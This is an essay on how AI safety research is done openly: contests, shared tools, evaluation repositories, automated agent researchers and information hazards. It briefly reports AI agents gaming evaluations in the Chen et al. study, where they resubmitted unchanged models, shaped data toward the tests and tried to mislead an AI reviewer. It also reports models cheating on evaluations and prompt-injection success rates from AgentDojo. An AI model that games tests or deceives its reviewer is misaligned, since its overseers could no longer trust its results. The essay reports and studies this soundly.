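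Someone replied that there are exponentially many ways to change an imitator so that it behaves differently on strange inputs. Each would be more likely to arise than the honest translator, so most of the unusual reporters would be imitators too. The entrant thought it over and called the idea "an interesting dead end".

As with Deolalikar's proof, one serious flaw is enough to reject a proposal. A proposal with no known serious flaw might still fail in a case nobody has imagined.

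According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, the judges first evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to eight of them. By the end of the contest, ARC had received 197 proposals. It gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The main prizes averaged about $7,800, and 28% of the proposals received a prize or an honourable mention.

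The organisers wrote afterwards that the number and quality of the entries had surprised them, and that several contained tricks or counterexamples they had not seen before. But most entries explored approaches that ARC had already considered, and the entries overlapped more than the organisers had expected.

ARC had planned to release summaries of the proposals and their counterexamples only after the deadline. In Boudreau and Lakhani's programming contest, people tried more varied approaches when they could not see each other's work. Many of ARC's entrants still arrived at similar ideas, perhaps because they had all started from ARC's report on the problem. Earlier disclosure might have saved some of them from duplicating work.

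Some discussion did take place in public during the contest. In the comments on *Prizes for ELK proposals*, one person posted two short proposals and asked why ARC thought existing counterexamples already covered them. Other readers with the same idea could then learn from the answer.

A prizewinner wrote in the comments on *ELK First Round Contest Winners* that an earlier public comment by Scott Viteri had roughly doubled their chance of having the winning idea. The winner suggested giving Viteri 25% of the prize money and believed that ARC had done so. The figure came from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each person adds over every order in which they could join. Viteri adds nothing if he comes first and half the value of the prize if he comes second, which averages to a quarter.

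No entry solved the whole problem, which appears to be still open. ARC's own work moved to the more basic mathematical question of how to make sensible estimates by assuming that quantities are independent until there is a reason to think otherwise. ARC described this question as central to its approach to eliciting latent knowledge.

### A public list of research ideas

Many newcomers to AI safety have trouble finding a problem to work on. In 2022 Apart Research, a non-profit that helps people start work in the field, released AI Safety Ideas, a website that collected research ideas from forum posts and other public sources. Visitors could also add their own. Apart planned to develop the site into a platform where people could work together to test hypotheses, with rewards for results.

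Not many people seem to have finished research through the site, and Apart is now better known for its weekend research competitions. A list makes ideas easy to find, but somebody still has to spend weeks on one and find a reader who can judge the result. ARC offered money and promised that its researchers would read every entry by the deadline.

### Do alignment researchers stack?

In 2023 Nate Soares, the head of MIRI, argued that alignment researchers do not seem to "stack", meaning that having four times as many skilled people would not cut the time needed to about a quarter. In his experience, each new person able to lead research pursues a new direction. He saw no synergy between the programmes of Yudkowsky and Christiano, and thought that Vanessa Kosoy and others had each added a separate programme.

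Soares thought assistants and other support might double a leading researcher's speed, but not much more. He had tried several times, without success, to get people who could lead research to work in the same direction. He did not regard the variety of directions as a mistake, because new fields often grow this way. But if every direction would take 30 years to succeed, starting more would not bring a solution sooner.

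Several people replied that his example left out luck. Suppose each direction has the same small chance of success every year, with an average wait of 30 years. Ten independent directions would then produce a first success after three years on average, just as if ten people had shared the work perfectly. Another commenter thought both views could be partly right, because each direction might need some minimum time before it could succeed. The table shows the average wait for the first success, and its last column assumes a minimum of 15 years.

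| Number of directions | Each takes exactly 30 years | Average 30 years, no minimum | Average 30 years, minimum 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 years | 30 years | 30 years |
| 10 | 30 years | 3 years | 16.5 years |
| 100 | 30 years | 4 months | About 15 years |

The last column seems the most realistic, since a research programme usually needs years of preparation. It also suggests that going from ten directions to a hundred would help much less than going from one to ten.

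Many research directions may never succeed. If each has an independent 5% chance of working, ten give a 40% chance that at least one does, and fifty give a 92% chance. This resembles Kitcher's argument for spreading researchers across approaches. One group's work can also help others without formal collaboration, because newcomers who read about earlier failures can avoid repeating them.

Other commenters blamed the community's habits. One argued that academic researchers have to build on earlier work to get published, whereas on LessWrong, reinventing an idea in your own terms is more fun and earns more karma. Another pointed out that good researchers are not necessarily good managers, so a few failed attempts at coordination were to be expected.

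The open projects suggest that people can build on each other's work once they share a problem. Badger's suggestion, the disagreement point and Cotton-Barratt's example fitted together in one thread. Dai could repair his theory because he and his readers agreed on what it was supposed to do. Soares's point applies better to the earlier decision about which problem to work on. No one in these cases had to persuade a rival research leader to change direction.

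### How far experts agree

Researchers will find it hard to collaborate if they disagree about which proposals are promising. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured this disagreement in *TASTE* while building a test of whether AI models can judge safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for experiments in response to 45 questions. Ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience then scored the proposals from 1 to 5.

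For each question, four researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair. Random choices would match theirs about half the time.

| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
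| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Overall, the researchers agreed about as often as chance would predict. Discussion did not change this, except when they were very confident. Those cases made up less than a fifth of the comparisons after discussion.

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that a researcher had judged with strong confidence after discussion and scored at least two points apart. They also limited how often one proposal could appear. They estimated that experts agree 77% of the time on the remaining 92 pairs. These pairs had all looked clear to at least one expert, and typical agreement was much lower.

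The recorded discussions help explain why:

| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
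| Other | 19% |

Nearly a third of the disagreements came from misreading, unclear text or missing knowledge, which careful public discussion could often fix. Experiments might settle some disagreements about how well a technique would work. People who value novelty differently may keep disagreeing however much they discuss it, and could reasonably work on different things.

The study probably makes experts look more divided than they would be about a real decision. They spent an average of about six minutes assessing each proposal alone and four discussing it, and sometimes judged work outside their speciality. The proposals had also passed through several rounds of selection for quality, which may have left only small differences between many of them. The study doesn't test agreement about long theoretical programmes like those Soares had in mind, where evidence comes more slowly.

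Even so, an organiser should not choose a direction for a large group by a quick vote among experts. AI models could not yet make the choice either, since the best one in the study, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' choices 60% of the time. The models had no chance to discuss their answers. In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, one author defended this setup but conceded that it might be fairer to say the models did worse than pairs of researchers who had discussed the proposals.

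The Mathematical AI Safety Institute may be a better test of whether theorists can build on each other's work. Its founders announced it in September 2026 and plan to publish results quickly and informally. Its first full research semester begins in January 2027, so it has no results yet.

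## AI safety cases: experiments, software and datasets

Researchers who disagree about which theory to pursue can still use the same software, data and trained models. Many groups publish these when they finish a project. EleutherAI is the best-known group that has also done its research in public.

### EleutherAI

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a server on the chat platform Discord, where people planned to build a public version of GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model. Most of the early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. They wanted outsiders to be able to study such a model and its dangers.

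*EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022) describes how the group worked in its first two years. It had no formal membership, and anyone could join its server and read all but a few channels used for administration and moderation. BigScience and LAION had a similar reputation but were less open. BigScience worked in an invitation-only chat, and LAION did much of its research on a second, private server.

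A project usually started when somebody saw a new result and ran a small experiment alone. If other people were interested, that person recruited volunteers in the chat. Once they had a clear plan, they could ask for time on the group's shared computers and perhaps get their own channel, where other members followed the work and sometimes offered help. This reserved the shared computers for projects that already had a clear plan, but it probably also favoured ideas that were easy to get excited about.

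By 2022 the volunteers had released several language models, including GPT-NeoX-20B, the largest public English-language model at the time. They had also published the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of text for training models, and a toolkit for testing them. The server had reading groups for beginners and a section for technical discussion of alignment.

Phang and colleagues thought the informal tone made people more willing to share failed experiments and half-supported guesses, which papers usually leave out. Some newcomers with little background in computer science and no research experience became core contributors or led projects within weeks. These are anecdotes from people who stayed, so they don't show how many newcomers left without contributing.

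Nearly all the discussion was in writing, so newcomers could search old messages. Phang and colleagues believed this made it easy to catch up, though they also described the discussion channels as sometimes chaotic. Searching helps only if newcomers know what to look for, so a short summary of each project would still have been useful.

Volunteers often lost interest after an enthusiastic start. Some delivered their part late or not at all, which delayed everyone who depended on it. Other groups could take ideas from the chat and publish them without credit. Members sometimes cited their own tweets to show they had been first, much as Gowers expected mathematicians to rely on dated comments. This did not always work, but they decided the benefits of openness outweighed the loss.

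In 2023 EleutherAI set up a non-profit institute with full-time staff and kept its public server. Paid researchers can finish work that volunteers drop. That year the group released Pythia, a set of 16 language models with 154 saved copies of each from different points in training. People can use them to study how a behaviour develops without paying to train a model.

In 2025, EleutherAI worked with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, on a study called *Deep Ignorance*. The researchers removed text about dangerous biology from the training data and trained new models on the rest. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material. Anyone on a chat server can suggest an experiment like this, but it requires training several models from scratch, so a few people with access to large computers have to do most of the work.

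### Shared tools for interpretability

Interpretability researchers can do a lot with small models, which makes it easier for volunteers to enter the field. In one common experiment, a researcher gives a model two prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", and copies the numbers that one part of the model computes in the first run into the same part in the second. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that part carried information about the city.

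TransformerLens, a library that Neel Nanda released in 2022, makes interpretability experiments much quicker to write. It loads dozens of public models and gives corresponding parts of them the same names, so code written for one model often works on another. When a volunteer adds support for a new model, other people can repeat their earlier experiments on it.

Neuronpedia is a website for looking at features, which are patterns inside a model that respond to something recognisable, such as the ends of plural nouns. It hosts collections from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and a team at Fudan University, as well as work by community contributors. Visitors can inspect all of this in a browser without writing code.

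Outsiders also improve the tools. One Neuronpedia newsletter lists a program for replicating interpretability papers and a test set of about 16,000 artificial features. The test set makes new methods easier to check because researchers know which features a method should find, which they don't know for a real model.

Shared tools also make lists of research problems more useful. In late 2022 Nanda published *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which rates the difficulty of each problem and gives advice on how to start. About thirty researchers published a more technical list in January 2025. With TransformerLens and a small model, a newcomer can often begin work on one of Nanda's problems the same day. In alignment theory, a newcomer may first have to work out what would count as progress.

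### Replicating circuit tracing

In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a method for tracing some of the steps a language model takes on the way to an answer:

1. Researchers train a transcoder, a simplified substitute for part of the model, whose features are easier to interpret.
2. They give the model a prompt and record which features become active.
3. They calculate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the answer, and draw the result as an attribution graph.
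4. They remove the least important connections, then change some of the features to test whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

For a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph shows a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin.

Anthropic had used circuit tracing on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model whose internal workings outsiders could not inspect. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library that applies the method to open models. Participants in the company's fellowship programme wrote most of the library. EleutherAI wrote a separate library, and the interpretability company Goodfire wrote its own version for internal use.

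In August, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) announced a joint report by people from these three organisations, as well as Google DeepMind and Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia. In the report, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors found that the new versions reproduced many of the original findings. The graphs generally made sense, although some parts were missing or impossible to interpret. The mechanisms were less interesting than those in Haiku because the models were smaller.

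Separate code made this a better check than rerunning Anthropic's library, since a programming mistake in one version was unlikely to appear in the others. Goodfire studied how GPT-2, an old OpenAI model, decides whether one number is greater than another. Its *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* reports that the results supported the method but suggested possible differences in how such substitutes represent a computation.

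The groups then compared several transcoder designs. Designs in which a feature could affect all later layers of the model generally gave better graphs than those in which it affected only one, even with the same number of parameters. The researchers also tried to improve one design with further training. This brought the substitute's predictions closer to the original model's but slightly lowered the score for how much of the computation its features captured, from 0.723 to 0.705, so they dropped the idea. Publishing this result lets other groups avoid spending time on the same plausible improvement.

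They also found a way to train transcoders with much less storage. Researchers usually shuffle the training data, which for a small Llama model would have meant storing more than 130 terabytes. Training without shuffling was less stable but had little effect on the result. The storage saving may matter more to a volunteer with one computer than a slightly better design would.

All the groups used the same basic method, so they could all have missed the same things. Other research suggests that language models represent numbers along a kind of spiral and add them with something like trigonometry. The attribution graphs instead showed separate features for particular combinations of numbers, as if the model were using a lookup table. Each graph also covers only one prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general.

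By August 2025, people had made more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. The site makes the method easy to try, but somebody still has to test whether each graph is right and whether its pattern holds for other prompts.

### The rules of Inspect Evals

An evaluation is a set of tasks for an AI system and the code that runs the tasks and scores the results. In 2024, the UK AI Security Institute started Inspect Evals, a collection of evaluations, with two non-profits, Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute, so that researchers could run many evaluations with the same software. The collection grew to more than 120 evaluations.

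At first, contributors mostly rewrote published evaluations for the shared system. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes five-week programmes in which one manager supervised five to ten volunteer engineers. Each volunteer wrote a plan, which the manager and another volunteer reviewed before any programming began. The volunteers later checked each other's code in pairs.

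Contributors then ran a leading model on part of the evaluation and compared its score with the published one. If the scores differed by more than 5%, somebody had to investigate. Such differences occurred fairly often because the original researchers had not published their exact settings. To save money, contributors often tested only 10 to 20% of the tasks or spent at most $100, so they could miss rare errors.

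People also read the logs, which record everything a model did during a test, to find problems they can't see in the final score. A model may score zero because a tool is broken, or score well because it found a way to cheat.

The rules became stricter over time. Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Checklist* required a report on whether the evaluation measured what it was supposed to measure, plus an analysis of the logs for each model tested. AI agents could write both, but a human maintainer had to approve the submission.

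In autumn 2025, Arcadia Impact warned in its funding request, *Inspect Evals*, that the project's maintainers would have only about two-thirds of the engineering time they needed to answer most contributors within three days. Donors provided the $50,000 it asked for. But users at government institutes were already doing their own checks because they did not fully trust the code. They had found evaluations that crashed, cheating that nobody had noticed, and errors in datasets. The shared collection loses much of its advantage when every user checks the same evaluation separately.

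On 8 May 2026 the maintainers of Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new evaluations. *About the Register* explains that they could no longer maintain quality in one package, and that thorough checks made contributing too hard. New evaluations now stay in their authors' own repositories, and the project lists them in a register.

| | Until May 2026 | Since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What a contributor submits | The code, tests and reports on the evaluation's quality | A short file that points to a fixed version of the code in a public repository |
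| Main checks | Whether the evaluation is valid and its results match earlier ones | Whether the code looks runnable and safe and fits its description |
| Who checks | Programs and human reviewers, often with help from AI | Programs and an AI reviewer, with maintainers able to overrule the AI |
| Who maintains the code | The project | The contributor |

Contributors who think a check has wrongly blocked their submission can appeal to the maintainers. The older quality standards are now only advice, and the project plans to show users how far each evaluation meets them. This makes contributing much easier but leaves users with more of the work of judging quality.

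Only people whom the maintainers have approved in advance can now propose changes to the main code of Inspect Evals, according to its *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026). Anyone else who finds an error can report it and upload logs that demonstrate it. A log may be easier to assess than a stranger's fix, which could introduce a new error. Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* encourages people to use AI agents for programming but requires a human to review and test the code. Contributors must also answer human reviewers in their own words.

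Because the collection is public, outsiders can examine it too. Qin and Tong (2026), in *What Does an Evaluation License?*, tried to reconstruct published results from 124 of its evaluations and succeeded for only 14. For the other 110, the necessary records were missing or had not been linked to the result. The code might still work, but rerunning it cannot show whether the old results were counted correctly.

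The counting method can change a test's result. AgentDojo tests how often an attacker can get an AI system to follow hidden instructions. Under the published method, attacks succeeded 21% of the time against Google's Gemini 2.0 and 27% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Under another method, which Qin and Tong regarded as disputed, the figures were 32% and 20%, which reversed the two models' ranking. Claude 3.5 did best under both methods. An open collection therefore needs to keep the original answers and the counting rules as well as the code.

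### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Many people can help without maintaining software if organisers give them a target that a computer can measure. The Inverse Scaling Prize of 2022, for example, was a contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, although larger models usually do better. Such tasks could reveal training flaws that would become more serious as models grew.

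*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest that offered up to $250,000 in prizes, including a grand prize of $100,000. An entry needed at least 300 examples, results from several sizes of GPT-3 and an argument that the task mattered. The organisers then tested it on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, which made it harder to win with a task that exploited a peculiarity of one set of models. They also paid people to answer a sample of the questions, because wrong answers in a task's key could easily make better models look worse.

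One winning task told the model to write a quote ending in "heavy" and gave it the beginning "Absence makes the heart grow". Larger models were more likely to complete the saying with "fonder". Another task told the model to redefine π as 462 and asked for the first digit of π, and larger models were more likely to answer 3.

The contest had two rounds, with 50 entries in the first and 49 in the second. First-round entrants could use the organisers' feedback to improve their entries for the second. In total, 11 entries won third prizes of $5,000 each. The organisers awarded no second or grand prize, mainly because the entries did not show convincingly enough that failing the task would cause serious problems in the real world. People had to judge this, although a program could measure whether larger models did worse on the task.

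Tests on a larger model soon changed the result for most of the tasks. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested the 11 tasks on a Google model trained with about five times as much computing as any in the contest. Performance still fell steadily as models grew on only four tasks. On six it fell and then improved, and on the last it improved throughout. Adding one solved example to the prompt ended the steady decline on all four.

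Wei and colleagues suggested that many of the tasks contained an easier task that led to the wrong answer. For example, the easier task in "A beagle is not a type of what?" is to answer as if the word "not" were missing. In their explanation, a small model answers at random, a medium-sized one does the easier task, and a large one takes the "not" into account. The largest model often did no better than the smallest, so the improvement did not mean that the models had mastered the tasks.

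*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested nine of the tasks on newer models and varied how long they reasoned before answering. More reasoning mostly helped or made no difference on these tasks, but it reduced accuracy on some new ones. In one question, the model had to count the games "you" have, given a board game, a video game and some irrelevant percentages. Claude Opus 4 answered 2 without extended reasoning and 26 after a long calculation.

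The contest did not establish a lasting law about larger models, but its entries remained useful for finding out how models fail. Most participants did not need to understand how language models are trained, because they needed only one good example of a mistake, which someone could find by playing with a model for an evening.

### Weekend hackathons

Apart Research, the non-profit that released the list of research ideas, also runs hackathons. Teams have a weekend to study a question in AI safety and write a short report, which judges score. Promising teams can apply for a longer programme that helps them turn the report into a paper.

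About 70 people took part in Apart's interpretability hackathon in November 2022 and submitted 25 projects. The winner, Alex Foote, had written a program to find out what makes a neuron (a small unit inside a model) respond. It shortened a text until only the words needed to make the neuron respond were left, then tried replacing those words with others. Foote and several more experienced researchers developed this work into *Neuron to Graph*, a paper published in 2023.

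One such paper doesn't show how often a weekend hackathon leads to good research. To find out, researchers would have to follow all 25 teams, including those that stopped on Sunday evening, and ask whether the successful ones would have done the work anyway. Seventy people working for two days put in 140 person-days, which would be a lot of effort if a hackathon usually produced one paper. It might still be worthwhile as a way for people to find collaborators and discover whether they enjoy the work.

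### AI agents on measurable problems

By 2026, AI agents could do many of the small experiments that suit a hackathon. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten problems, including deception, flattery and made-up facts. For each one, the agents had to find a way to retrain a small public model to misbehave less without losing much of its general ability.

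Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on a problem together for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed methods and trained a model for about 30 minutes at a time. They posted their results and code to a shared forum, where the others could build on them.

Each problem had several tests. The score for each test was (new result − old result) / (perfect result − old result), so an improvement from 60% to 80% scored 0.5. Chen and colleagues combined the scores using their geometric mean, which multiplies them together before taking a root. This meant an agent could not do well by improving on only some tests. Scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 gave a combined score of 0, whereas an ordinary average would have given 0.33.

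For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas. They submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. At about $4 an hour for each agent, this cost roughly $130 in model use, excluding the computers used for training. One person's eight hours cost $1,200.

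Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair to the human researchers, who had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed. The agents tried about 150 methods per problem, learned from the results and kept the best one. Picking the highest score would slightly overstate the agents' performance even if all the methods were equally good. A better comparison would let people revise their ideas too, though most volunteers on an open project could not run 150 experiments in two days.

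Chen and colleagues gave the agents one of the researchers' ideas to start from in 30 runs and let them choose their own direction in another 30. Both sets did about equally well, so starting from a human idea did not help. This doesn't mean that human research was useless to the agents, because all of them had read the same earlier research, and those given a human idea were allowed to abandon it.

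Sharing results seemed to help. On the flattery problem, the agents scored 23% with the forum and 17% without it, although this compared single runs. The agents also tended to converge on similar methods, as people did in the programming contest. On flattery, 98% of their methods used the same basic approach. When Chen and colleagues made agents look for more original methods, the winning method for one problem did much better in a separate test, but the winning method for another did worse.

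About 2.4% of the agents' 1,601 methods involved cheating. Most often, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. Others built training data to resemble the tests or tried to mislead the AI system that reviewed their plans. Chen and colleagues checked every run and confirmed that none of the methods they reported came from these attempts. An open project that accepted work from thousands of agents would need similar checks, which would be harder if the project couldn't see what the agents had done.

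These results reduce the need for a crowd to search for better training methods once good tests exist. But the agents could do nothing about a failure that nobody had noticed or measured. A large and varied group might be good at finding such failures, because a nurse, a translator and a programmer ask AI systems for different things and notice different mistakes. Turning a complaint into a reliable test takes more skill, but AI agents can already do much of the programming.

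People are also still useful for checking the tests. An agent that tries 150 methods is likely to find any flaw in the scoring, so a mistake that once made a results table slightly wrong can now lead to a badly trained model.

Chen and colleagues published their code and tests, so outsiders can repeat the experiments on small models. Outsiders can't repeat a further experiment, in which Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, because only Anthropic had that version. The retrained version reached a safety score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. An outside group could still write a test for an eleventh problem, see whether the published methods fix it, and send Anthropic the cases where they fail.

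## Results that may be dangerous to publish

An open project usually publishes its work before anyone has asked whether it should. This is harmless for most research, but some true results can help people do damage. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk of harm from spreading true information.

AI safety researchers have three main worries about publishing results. A result might help people misuse AI, for example by showing how to get a chatbot to give instructions for making a weapon. It might speed up progress in AI capabilities, so that powerful systems arrive before anyone knows how to make them safe. Publishing a safety test can also make it less useful, because developers or AI systems may learn to pass it without the systems becoming safer.

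Information can be dangerous even without details. Bostrom distinguishes data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, from idea hazards, such as the thought of using nuclear fission to make a bomb. A capable group may need only the idea, or the news that somebody else has succeeded. Even discussing public information can be an attention hazard, because an adversary has many possible ways to do harm and a discussion among experts may point to the best ones. Clumsy attempts to suppress an idea can also draw an adversary's attention to it.

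Bostrom also thinks that the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, because the information may do much more good than harm. But people have to decide which results are exceptions, and they will sometimes disagree.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose several people know a result that would do harm if it came out. They all want what is best for the world, and any of them can publish it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, worked out how likely publication is:

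1. Each person has a probability p of wrongly judging the result safe, and so a probability 1 − p of judging it correctly.
2. If n people judge independently, the chance that they all judge correctly is (1 − p)^n.
3. The result stays private only if they all do, so it comes out with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each person independently has a 5% chance of deciding to publish a result, it gets published 23% of the time with five people, 64% with twenty and over 99% with a hundred. Nobody in this model is selfish or biased, and the group's average opinion may be quite accurate, but the person most in favour of publishing makes the decision.

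Bostrom and colleagues mention the hydrogen bomb as a possible real example. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had kept the secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy prevented proper public scrutiny of policy.

In an open project, n is the number of people who reach a result, or hear about it privately, and could post it. It doesn't include readers, since the result is already public by the time they see it. A project with a thousand readers may therefore have an n of only three. But openness probably raises n, because public progress brings more people within one step of the same result.

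The formula also assumes that people make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that four out of five harmful results are so obviously dangerous that nobody misjudges them, while each person has a 25% chance of misjudging the fifth. The average error rate is still 5%, but with twenty people only about 20% of harmful results get out, which is nearly all of the deceptive ones and none of the others.

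Discussing a possibly dangerous result before publishing it can correct mistakes, but it also reveals the result to everyone consulted. Bostrom and colleagues add that people often still disagree after a full discussion, so a group may need a rule for deciding whether to publish.

The table shows how much the rule matters for twenty people who judge independently. It assumes each has a 5% chance of judging a harmful result safe and the same chance of judging a safe result harmful.

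| How many of the 20 must approve | Harmful result published | Safe result withheld |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | Almost never |
| 2 | 26% | Almost never |
| 3 | 8% | Almost never |
| 11 (a majority) | Almost never | Almost never |
| 20 (everyone) | Almost never | 64% |

Requiring everyone's approval reverses the unilateralist's curse, because one overcautious person can then block useful work. A majority vote avoids both problems here, but it would do much worse if most of the group shared a false assumption.

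People can also correct for the curse without a vote. Someone who wants to publish when nobody else has done so should take the others' silence as evidence against publishing. In one version of the model, the value of acting varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and so do people's errors in estimating it. If only one person is able to act, they would do so whenever their estimate is above zero. With two people, each should act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1.

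One objection is that people who defied their colleagues have often done a lot of good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone more generally. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier scholars may have been too deferential for other reasons. They also suggest that a fair vote might include the people a decision affects, who might have supported Ellsberg.

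A group that is unsure whether to publish a result has good reason to lean towards caution, because it can still publish later but can't undo publication. Waiting still has a downside, especially if other people need the result to make AI systems safer in the meantime.

### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the largest version of GPT-2, a language model, because people might use it to produce fake news and reviews in bulk. Two master's students soon published their own version to show that holding it back was futile. Other researchers defended publication with arguments from computer security, where people usually disclose a flaw after the software's maker has had time to fix it.

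In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask whether those arguments apply to AI research. They consider whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. The people who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to apply a result but not to discover it. For defenders, they ask whether publication would lead more people to look for a defence, whether an effective defence is possible, and how hard it would be to get everyone to adopt it.

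These questions give different answers for a software flaw and for an alignment method that also makes models more useful.

| Question | Software flaw | Alignment method that makes models more useful |
|---|---|---|
| Would people who might do harm find it anyway? | Often, since programs have many flaws | Leading companies might, but others are less likely to |
| Could they use it? | Easily, if someone publishes working code | Only if they can train models |
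| Is there a good defence? | Usually a patch, often within weeks | The method itself, if it works |
| Would the defence spread? | Often by automatic update | If developers adopt it, and the extra usefulness gives them a reason to |

Publishing software flaws is beneficial, provided the maker gets some warning. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast them with a weakness in master-key locks that a researcher published in 2003. Anyone with an ordinary key to a building could work out the master key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the system. AI misuse can be similarly hard to fix. For example, criminals have faked a chief executive's voice over the phone, and no software patch can change people's habit of recognising each other by voice.

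The case for disclosing software flaws may also have weakened since 2020. In August 2026 more than 100 companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks that use AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). If an AI system can quickly turn the description of a flaw into a working attack, more people can exploit the flaws that researchers publish, and a hospital that installs updates late is in more danger. But attackers could also use AI to find the flaw themselves, which makes secrecy less useful.

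The alignment method is harder to judge because the developers who might do harm are also the ones who need the defence. A developer who adopts it gets a safer and more useful model, and may then build a more powerful one sooner. Publishing the method is probably good if it will still work on that later model. If it won't, publication brings the danger sooner and provides no lasting protection. Training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers raises this problem, since alignment researchers helped develop the technique and it also made chatbots much more useful.

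MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018) gives two comparisons that help in judging whether an alignment result is safe to publish. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds so that rounding errors can't exceed what the user expects. It makes a calculation more reliable but no faster, so an alignment result like it would be safe to publish widely. Probability theory can't recognise a picture of a cat by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. An alignment result like probability theory might speed up AI in ways that nobody could foresee for years.

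Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the common argument that a result is safe to publish because somebody else will soon publish it. If everyone reasons this way, nobody withholds anything, so Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They deliberately left out the other benefits of openness, such as faster science and outside scrutiny of AI companies, so their conclusion doesn't settle whether to publish.

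### What safety organisations tried

In November 2018 MIRI made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning results would stay inside the organisation unless somebody decided to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit. Nate Soares thought MIRI's current insights had little practical use, but he couldn't tell where they might lead in five or ten years.

He also had a more immediate reason. MIRI researchers had noticed that they avoided ideas whose effects on AI capabilities they hadn't thought through. They reported thinking more freely in closed rooms and retreats, where they knew nothing would leave the group. These were their own impressions, but there is some similar evidence elsewhere. Bostrom cites a study that found signs that members of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee voiced less dissent after the committee began publishing detailed transcripts.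 Maynard, too, had posted more freely in Polymath8 while unaware of his audience.

Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, raise money and get feedback, and people outside might waste time repeating its work. He still thought the policy would speed up MIRI's research overall. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) reported that Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, welcomed the experiment because it would at least produce evidence about such a policy's effects.

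That evidence is hard to get, since outsiders can't judge research they haven't seen. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) reports that the policy was still in place the following May. By 2024 the organisation had turned towards policy work and public outreach, as *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* describes. MIRI might have made the same change if it had published everything, so the change doesn't show that secrecy held the research back.

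Conjecture, an AI safety company whose founders included members of EleutherAI, wrote more detailed rules. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covers only information that could speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work. It sorts projects into three levels:

| Level | Who may know | What it takes to relax the level |
|---|---|---|
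| Secret | People on a written list | Every project member and a coordinator must agree |
| Private | Named groups, such as another safety organisation | Every project member must agree, and so must a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | – |

Anyone at Conjecture could ask to make a new project secret, and the coordinator would normally agree. The rules even covered the company's interest in using a published technique for training models faster, since revealing that interest might draw attention to the technique.

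Conjecture limited each secret to a short list of people because a secret is harder to keep when more people know it. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 21%. At 99% each, it is 74%. The same calculation applies to the unilateralist's curse, where the risk is that one person misjudges rather than leaks.

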